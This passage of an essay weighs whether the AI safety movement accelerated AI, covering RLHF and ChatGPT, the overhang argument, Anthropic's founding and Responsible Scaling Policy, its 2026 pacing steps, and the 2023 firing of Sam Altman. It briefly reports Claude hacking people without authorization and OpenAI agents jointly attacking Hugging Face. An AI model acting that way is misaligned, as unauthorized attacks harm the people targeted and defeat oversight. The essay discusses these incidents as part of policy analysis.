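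Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreement when they converted the money into time. Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of a yearly total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and guessed that the whole ChatGPT release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI. In a footnote added much later, Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI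 forward by "a few days".

These are rough guesses, but even the higher one is only about four months, much less than critics imply when they say the movement started the race. The guesses don't account for Habryka's other worry, about who would be racing. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the smaller companies, and that regulation would be much harder once both were competing seriously.

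### What the evidence shows about RLHF

Ngo's best evidence against Christiano is a result from InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On this measure, RLHF improved the model more than making it a hundred times bigger did. Ngo finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence never discusses the result.

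But Ngo inserted a phrase into OpenAI's sentence saying that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which seems to be a mistake. The InstructGPT paper uses "GPT-3" for the original model and treats the supervised version as a separate baseline. The mistake matters because Christiano claimed that supervised fine-tuning would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, and a comparison with a model that had neither can't test that. Beth Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, also pointed out that InstructGPT had trained on labellers' preferences and was probably fitted too closely to them. Ngo conceded that allowing for this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

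A fairer test compares two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest improvement. One reader who had run small Turing tests on the earlier model found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better at conversation. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so even this test may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

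In February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that quickly became notorious for hostile and unhinged replies. Habryka thought it showed that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product. Ngo also cites Sydney and states as fact that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but in the 2023 discussion this was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that LaMDA and text-davinci-002 didn't.

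One reader suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. This fits the evidence fairly well and would also explain the commercial effect, since a large company will hesitate to release a chatbot that might threaten its customers.

Christiano made two concessions to Habryka that matter more than their argument about Sydney. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He could therefore have left RLHF to other people and spent those years on ideas that worked with small models. He also said that the better complaint against safety researchers was that they had helped to train language models at all. That complaint applies mainly to Amodei, and it seems right,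 because RLHF would have had little to improve without GPT-3.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also defended RLHF with the overhang argument, which favors making easy improvements early. He thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. He preferred that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies already spending heavily couldn't suddenly spend ten times more. He expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work while they had nearly dangerous systems to study, and he wanted that period to last.

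People who make this argument accept that dangerous AI will arrive sooner. Suppose that speeding up now brings it forward from 2035 to 2030, but that AI then takes two years instead of one to go from nearly dangerous to dangerous. Someone who thinks safety research gets done in that final period might accept the earlier date in exchange for the extra year.

Ngo thinks events have proved the argument wrong. Its defenders were counting mostly on a chip shortage to keep later progress slow. But the success of AI products has attracted so much money that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Altman used to tell Ngo that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang, he concluded that Altman had been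 lying about his motives.

Ngo's second objection is that many people in the movement, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve its own software very quickly without more chips. If they are right, the work they justified by citing the hardware overhang has brought that rapid improvement closer.

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which works on ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. He disagrees with Ngo about a great deal, but he wrote that the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credited Ngo's point about software. Another reader still defended the arguments, saying that a software explosion on fewer chips should be slower. A third accepted this but thought the timing had turned out about as badly as possible, because the explosion now looks likely to come just as spending on hardware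 is growing fastest.

The logic of the overhang argument still holds, but using it requires forecasting which ingredient of AI progress will be scarce years later. Christiano's version also had a weakness that he might have noticed in 2023. Getting companies to spend more on training sooner gives chip makers a reason to build more factories, which increases the supply of the hardware that was supposed to be the limit.

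### Marks's reply to Ngo

Marks has an obvious interest in defending work like his own, but he told Ngo that he should stop doing it if Christiano's choices had made the world worse, and that he wouldn't argue that this time was different. He said he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team, and would have made the same choices as Christiano. But he wasn't convinced that those choices had made the world worse.

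Christiano first argued that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, and debate had seemed to succeed, they couldn't have known whether the arguing helped or the model had simply benefited from human labels. This is a good reason to study RLHF in a laboratory, but a much weaker reason to refine it until a company can put it in a product, as his team did.

Marks also thinks that alignment research will always have commercial value, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures. The paper *Safetywashing* partly supports him. A co-author wrote in reply to Ngo that about half the safety benchmarks they had tested, including those for human preferences, were highly correlated with general capabilities. But that result also supports the critics, since a company could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

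If commercial value is unavoidable, it can't by itself show that a piece of research was a mistake, but it may show that worried people should have worked on something else. One reader argued that companies will fix, without help, whatever annoys their customers, so safety researchers should spend the years beforehand on dangers that customers never notice. Another replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on long before it's alarming enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. So extra work on obvious problems could still be useful, though probably less useful than it looks.

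One of Marks's favourite policy proposals would require AI companies to spend a lot of their computing power on published research. The history of RLHF suggests that some of this research would improve their own products and their competitors'. Marks would probably accept that, since he admitted that he has been publishing less lately, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it.

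Marks's most important argument is that present models could be much worse. He wrote that they are capable of doing a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Marks suspects that much of this comes from building AI out of language models, and he thinks Ngo assumes without much argument that the benefits were close to zero. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, had reached a similar view of present models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub (2025), he called most of them "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones.

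Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but attributed most of this to luck. He still declined to weigh the benefits against the harm. Marks compared himself to an engineer who improves the targeting of weapons to spare civilians, knowing this will also help the army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a group that foresees the First World War and starts working on weapons, until nobody can tell which members are still trying to prevent the war and which are making excuses.

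The people Ngo criticises mostly agreed that speeding up AI was bad but said that the benefits of their work outweighed it. To show that they failed by their own standard, he has to show that capabilities gained more than alignment did, and Marks is right that he hasn't. His charge of self-deception doesn't depend on that comparison, but the evidence for it is mixed. Christiano left OpenAI for a small organisation that does theoretical research, as did Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT. Irving left DeepMind for the British government's AI safety institute, and wrote that the arguments for doing safety research inside AI companies were often correct but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". People who only wanted to be near power wouldn't have made these moves, although Ngo replies that a few years at an AI company already bring most of the money and prestige.

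Ngo changed his mind slightly about how foreseeable the harm was. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised the follow-up paper in which Christiano's team used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky explained that he particularly liked that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time" and looks bad only in hindsight.

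Christiano hoped RLHF would lead to methods that work on AI systems cleverer than the people supervising them, but it hasn't yet. In November 2026 he told Patel that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

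## Backing Anthropic as a safer competitor

The Amodeis and some of their colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They no longer trusted Altman with powerful AI and wanted to show that a company could build it carefully. People in the AI safety movement supplied much of the early money and many of the staff. These supporters had already seen people who shared their worries lose control of DeepMind and OpenAI, so they can't plead inexperience as easily as those who helped start the earlier companies.

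### The case for a third company

Anthropic's founders believed that safety researchers had to work on the most capable models, because weaker ones don't misbehave in the ways that matter most. They also felt they had to hurry. Karen Hao reports that the scaling laws some of them had discovered implied steadily rising training costs, so a company that started late might never catch up.

They also hoped to change how other companies behaved, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish its safety methods for others to use, and its good practices would attract talented people whom rivals also wanted. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic would also publish detailed analyses of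 the risks and argue for sensible laws, with the authority of a company that builds the models.

Amodei set a demanding standard, which was that Anthropic should make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been without the company. Being more careful than OpenAI isn't enough to meet it, because even the most careful company can do harm if it makes its competitors go faster.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compared the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and admitted that the company wasn't confident it would go well. Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic*, found the statement "awfully unpersuasive". He objected that it didn't discuss the huge incentives to speed up that the founders, funders and employees would face, or explain why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He was right to raise both points,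 and anyone could have raised them in 2021.

### Who paid for it and who joined

Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round, in which Anthropic raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. In 2022 Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, with more money from Tallinn. Scott Alexander wrote the same year that most of the $580 million came from rationalists and effective altruists whom the company's talk of safety had convinced.

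The movement also endorsed Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity for effective altruists, recommended the company to engineers and was still doing so in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board. Paul Christiano became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to elect most of the company's directors and keep it to its mission. Holden Karnofsky, who had given up his OpenAI board seat because of his wife's role at Anthropic, was working at Anthropic himself by 2025.

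Anthropic might well have found money elsewhere. Its founders had just built the most impressive language model in the world, and Schmidt's investment shows there was interest outside the movement. But ordinary venture capitalists would probably have wanted a product sooner. Amodei said in 2021 that the company expected to concentrate on research for the time being, and its investors let it. So the early backers gave Anthropic some time to do research before releasing a product, which is more than Tallinn and Musk achieved by investing in DeepMind.

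Anthropic's backers in the AI safety movement didn't secure lasting control at the company. In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, complained that Muehlhauser had left the board and nobody with a background in AI safety had replaced him. The trustees had instead chosen Jay Kreps, a technology executive, and then Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. Anthropic praised both for their experience of building large companies. Ellen also pointed out that the trust was supposed to have five members but had been short of that number for almost two years. This doesn't prove that the directors neglect safety, but people who had lost their influence on OpenAI's board in much the same way might have tried harder to keep it at Anthropic.

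### Second-best models

Many in the movement thought Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. According to one critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, employees and others the impression that the company would release only second-best models.

Anthropic's written statements were narrower than a promise to stay behind its competitors. In 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities in public.

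Anthropic did hold back at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Richard Ngo criticizes the company harshly in *What just happened?* but calls this decision laudable. The decision may also have been very expensive, since Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot. But it delayed the chatbot boom by a few months at most, because OpenAI did not wait.

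The restraint didn't last. In April 2023, a month after Anthropic published its core views, TechCrunch reported on an investor document in which the company said it wanted to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best available. In July 2023 it offered a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus followed in March 2024 and became popular with programmers. That October Anthropic was the first company to release an agent that could operate a web browser by itself, though it worked badly.

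Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance on what other companies had, so someone could argue that Anthropic was still keeping its word in 2024. That argument no longer holds, because in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it compared. Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

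Amodei now says openly that the Race to the Top works much better for a company at the frontier, and calls this a lesson he has learned repeatedly. He may be right, but early supporters thought they were backing a different plan, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the change. Investors share some of the blame because they could have asked for the promise in writing.

### Research at the frontier

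The founders' first argument was that safety researchers need frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) partly supports it. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of powerful AI, and compares experimenting on them to studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

This helps his case today but weakens it for the early years. If studying the models of 2023 was like studying bacteria, the ones Anthropic trained in 2021 and 2022 can't have been very informative either. Defenders have to say that the company needed to build those models in order to study the later ones. That is plausible, because nobody can start a frontier company from nothing in 2026, but it means that the backers funded years of faster AI development before they got most of the research they wanted.

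Ngo criticizes Anthropic's early research but admires some of it, especially Chris Olah's interpretability work, which tries to find out what is happening inside a model. Ellen blames Anthropic's researchers for speeding up AI development and sees no safety advance large enough to make up for it. Neither measures the benefits carefully, and Anthropic's defenders have the same difficulty measuring how much the company accelerated its rivals.

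The most awkward testimony comes from Anthropic's own staff. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years there, and 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave, so he had no obvious financial reason to attack the company. He told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

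*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A tobacco company's head of research would probably lose his job for saying something similar. The movement backed Anthropic partly in the hope of getting that openness. But Hubinger was also admitting that five years of working on frontier models hadn't given the company a way to control what it was building.

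### What rivals copied

Anthropic's most influential safety policy was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it announced in September 2023. The company pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped that competitors would make similar commitments and that governments would eventually turn them into law.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies had safety researchers who might have proposed something similar anyway, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Still, the order of events is what the Race to the Top predicts.

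People in the movement disagreed about how much these policies helped. Christiano, who had become an Anthropic trustee a month earlier, thought they reduced the risk meaningfully because they made a pause more likely if a company couldn't put protections in place in time, but he said they were no substitute for regulation. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, replied that Anthropic's policy lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and let companies promise more than they delivered. Oliver Habryka objected to the name because it implies that a company can scale up AI responsibly and should be scaling it up.

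In the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped the part that Christiano had found most valuable, its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. This is one of nine complaints that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, made in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces them along with Amodei's reply. Calvin also said that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules about how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

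Anthropic's commitment to stop was useful because it was inflexible, even though a company can reasonably want flexibility. With a firm commitment, rivals, employees and governments know what the company will do when stopping is expensive. If Anthropic can revise the commitment as that moment approaches, rivals have little reason to make stricter ones, and they may copy the revision as readily as they copied the original.

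The best recent example of rivals following Anthropic came on 12 September 2026. Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and within hours Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied, "Dario is right." *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) says the heads of all the main competitors had agreed with Amodei by that night, though two days earlier Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had objected to slowing down. The White House accord later that month also recommended something like embedded evaluators.

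That was quick, but posting on social media requires little commitment. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, noted that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position after President Trump attacked it two days later. Embedded evaluators also don't require a company to give up any capability or delay any product. Rivals have readily copied Anthropic's policies on testing and disclosure, but there is much less evidence that they will copy it when it gives something up.

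Mowshowitz has a different objection, that Anthropic's good practices lead other companies to improve theirs, but its good models also push them to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best practices in the industry are still far from adequate. The trade would look better to someone who agreed with Amodei that careful engineering can make the risks very small.

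Amodei admits in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So Anthropic can choose how hard to compete, but it doesn't always talk as if it can. After the White House accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment drew one of three complaints from Calvin on which Amodei agreed the company could have done better.

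### Anthropic's voice in government

Anthropic supported SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular and backing it was politically risky. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic has also supported export controls on chips, a decision he says cost it money.

Anthropic also clashed with the Department of War, which wanted it to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Its 2021 backers could reasonably cite this as a case where it mattered who ran the company, since Google had dropped its own pledge on weapons.

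Anthropic's advice to lawmakers is less impressive. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden a good deal of state AI law. Calvin thought the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill at all. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft only put some ideas the company had supported for months into legal language, and that Amodei's proposals for pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulates a bill to show what it is willing to accept.

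Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also said the law shouldn't weaken developers' existing liability for harm, and that the government should be able to block unacceptably dangerous models, including ones a company uses only internally. Perhaps the critics changed his mind, or perhaps he had always wanted more than his lobbyists thought they could get. Either way, the movement got a better position from Anthropic by publicly attacking the company than it had by trusting it.

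Calvin lists another reason for lawmakers to be careful. After several incidents in which Claude hacked people without authorization, Anthropic wrote to Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. A company knows more about its own models than anyone else does, but it also has more reason to play down their failures.

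Anthropic's influence over the current administration is limited. The government took the company's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### The charge of moderate accelerationism

Ellen's essay is the most detailed case against having backed Anthropic. He argues that the company's founders were in effect "moderate accelerationists" who repeatedly sped up AI and gave poor reasons for thinking this was safer. He says he isn't trying to be balanced, and that his criticism probably doesn't apply to people who joined later.

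Much of Ellen's evidence is about Amodei's years at OpenAI. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He denies that somebody else would have built it soon, citing Hao's reporting that other companies hesitated. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, couldn't persuade its leaders to pool their resources on one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, and Chinese companies also waited.

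Even if Ellen is right about this, founding Anthropic was not necessarily a mistake. GPT-3 already existed by 2021, and its builders could have found work whatever the movement did, including by staying at OpenAI and helping Altman. The evidence about OpenAI is more useful for judging Anthropic's backers, who gave a great deal of money to people who had just sped up AI, because those people promised to be careful with it.

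Ellen's best argument against Anthropic itself is that it repeats a pattern. People worried about AI started OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI under Altman. The founders of all three companies used their concern about safety to raise money and recruit engineers. Then they needed much more money and computing power, which only very large companies could supply. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by 2025. An investor in 2021 could have seen this happen at DeepMind and OpenAI and asked why Anthropic would be different.

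In a related criticism, Ngo thinks Anthropic's leaders ignore how far Amodei's "early racing on behalf of OpenAI" created the problem that he now says he is solving by racing on behalf of Anthropic. This doesn't settle what Amodei should do next, since he may still be the best-placed person to solve a problem he helped create. But it makes it harder to see Anthropic as merely responding to a race outside anyone's control. Amodei's recent essays would be more convincing if they discussed his own part in the race.

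To outsiders, Anthropic's success has made its connection to the movement more embarrassing. Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization" and worries about the billions that effective altruists will get from its stock market listing. Much of that money may fund AI safety work, which would be a real return on the 2021 investment but would also leave the movement dependent on an AI company's share price.

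### Alexander's case for staying friendly

In 2022, before the first Claude was released, Alexander tried to explain why people who feared AI weren't fighting the companies that built it. He compared the situation to a world in which oil executives and Greenpeace belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He found the closeness between the two sides strange but mostly defended it.

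His main argument was that a campaign by the movement to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that could be shamed, namely DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He said that he had made up the dates and that a delay of thirty years might change the answer.

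He thought friendliness also brought practical benefits. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. They might agree to voluntary limits or help write regulations. And the movement needed to recruit AI researchers, who would be less willing to listen to people trying to abolish their field.

Parts of this have held up well. The three companies he named still held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's ranking in November 2026. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of frontier companies helped the movement by signing a letter that asked the government to slow AI down. They probably would not have signed a letter organised by people who had spent four years being hostile to them.

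Other parts of the record look worse. OpenAI broke up its team working on controlling superintelligence, despite the movement's goodwill. Friendliness also did harm that Alexander didn't count, because people who hoped to work with the companies stopped criticising them. Ngo says this happened to him.

Alexander's argument also justifies less than people use it to justify. It is a reason not to fight Anthropic, and someone can accept it without buying the company's shares, joining its board or sending it engineers. Alexander noticed that his friends kept founding and funding AI companies, which goes further than declining to fight them. He thought Anthropic would probably eventually become the kind of company it was founded as an alternative to.

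### The pacing essays as a test

In September 2026 Amodei said the frontier companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, acting together like fanatics. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

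Critics immediately asked what Anthropic would do about its own pace. By Calvin's account, it had agreed to deals for $500 billion of computing power and set up a team to design its own chips. It was spending heavily on using AI to speed up its research, and Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call to slow down. That fairly answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it also means Anthropic's ordinary business includes the self-improvement that alarmed him.

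On 30 November Amodei announced two voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until January because it had decided that the model needed better alignment and the company needed better security against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, where one reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

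The company will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to set at 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project modelled both steps and found that the 14-day wait does more, though it sounds smaller. The training delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland and his colleagues call the announcement a step in the right direction.

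Even the legal version would fall well short of what Amodei says he needs. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates come from one model of a process nobody has seen, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. But the delay from a 60-day wait would have to be about three times the estimate to reach even one year.

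In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought after the September essay that Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but revised that to 85 after the November essay.

Investors weren't alarmed either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but they don't usually rise when shareholders expect a sacrifice to ruin the company.

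People who backed Anthropic can fairly say that it delayed a training run when no law required it to, and that a company that had never worried about AI would be unlikely to do the same. They can add that only a frontier company could have tested a waiting period on itself, and that lawmakers will learn from the experiment. Mowshowitz, who is often exasperated by Anthropic, agrees that many of its choices required large sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

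The critics can fairly say that six weeks is a long delay only by the standards of a race that Anthropic is helping to run. Amodei measures the delay by how much of its lead the company gives up, and Lifland by how much later the danger arrives. Both measurements can be right, but Lifland's is the one that matters for the promise to make the world safer than it would be without Anthropic. The company can accept only small delays because it has close competitors, and its founders faced the same constraint when they decided to compete.

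This delay also differs from the policy Anthropic dropped, under which outsiders could have said in advance when the company ought to stop. Now Anthropic decides for itself and tells them afterwards. It seems to have decided well this time, but a lawmaker who wants it to delay again has no promise to hold it to.

If the Race to the Top works as Amodei describes, OpenAI and Google should now face pressure to postpone their own training runs. They matched his offer of embedded evaluators within hours, but they would have to give up much more to match six weeks of lost training.

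## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Anthropic's founders stopped trusting Sam Altman and left OpenAI to compete with him. Three years later, four of OpenAI's directors decided they couldn't trust him either and dismissed him. They had the legal power to do it, but he was back within five days. Two of the four came from effective altruism, so critics of the AI safety movement often cite the episode as evidence that its people can't govern anything important.

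### From Friday to Tuesday

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. Six directors remained after three left earlier in the year. Three of the six worked at OpenAI, with Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman* lists the three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, formerly of Open Philanthropy.

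On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman of the board. They said in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI over five years, had no warning.

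Altman spent the weekend trying to get reinstated. He says he was ready to accept the dismissal until other people fought it, but the New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16* describes him setting up a kind of headquarters at his house and spending more than twelve hours a day on calls. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without him and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In October 2025 testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the collapse would be consistent with the mission.

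On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate the two men. The employees said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

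Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back at first. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board and promised an independent review of what had happened.

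Much of the inside story came out through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. At the trial, which began in Oakland in April 2026, witnesses spent three weeks arguing about Altman's character. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has decided which of the sworn testimony about Altman's honesty to believe.

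### The blame for effective altruism

Critics blamed effective altruism before anybody outside the boardroom knew why the directors had acted. On Monday morning, while Altman was still out of a job, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) paired the crisis with the collapse a year earlier of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts admitted it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to OpenAI's troubles, but thought it a safe bet that the movement would become even less popular. The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson also paired the two events.

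Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. "Decel" is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down. People who repeated Armstrong's claim tended to leave out the condition.

In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed for The Information, Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and said they had put at risk free doctors and nearly free tutors for the whole world. He also mocked people with fancy titles who think they understand how start-ups work, using Toner's title as his example. Khosla was OpenAI's first venture investor, so he stood to lose a great deal of money that weekend.

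The news site Semafor wrote that effective altruism's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", a line that people remembered. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the next day in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, on his site Obsolete. He noted that Semafor had brought up Bankman-Fried's role in effective altruism without mentioning that Bankman-Fried had also funded Semafor. Bankman-Fried had supplied $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

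Lovely also thought the comparison with FTX was almost backwards. In 2018, effective altruists working at Bankman-Fried's trading firm tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risks. They didn't have the power to do it, so they resigned and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which kept him on its American board until 2019. The movement's leaders did too little about that warning, whereas at OpenAI two people from the movement heard similar claims about Altman and tried to remove him. Both episodes ended badly, but a critic can't easily trace them to the same way of thinking.

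### Who was behind the dismissal

Semafor counted Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as directors with deep ties to effective altruism. Lovely found the evidence of D'Angelo's ties very thin. D'Angelo had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and was said to have voiced similar worries about AI. None of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked considered him one of them. The Effective Altruism Forum had 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo.

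Before the crisis, OpenAI said that none of its directors were effective altruists. Lovely dismissed the claim because Toner and McCauley had extensive ties to effective altruism.

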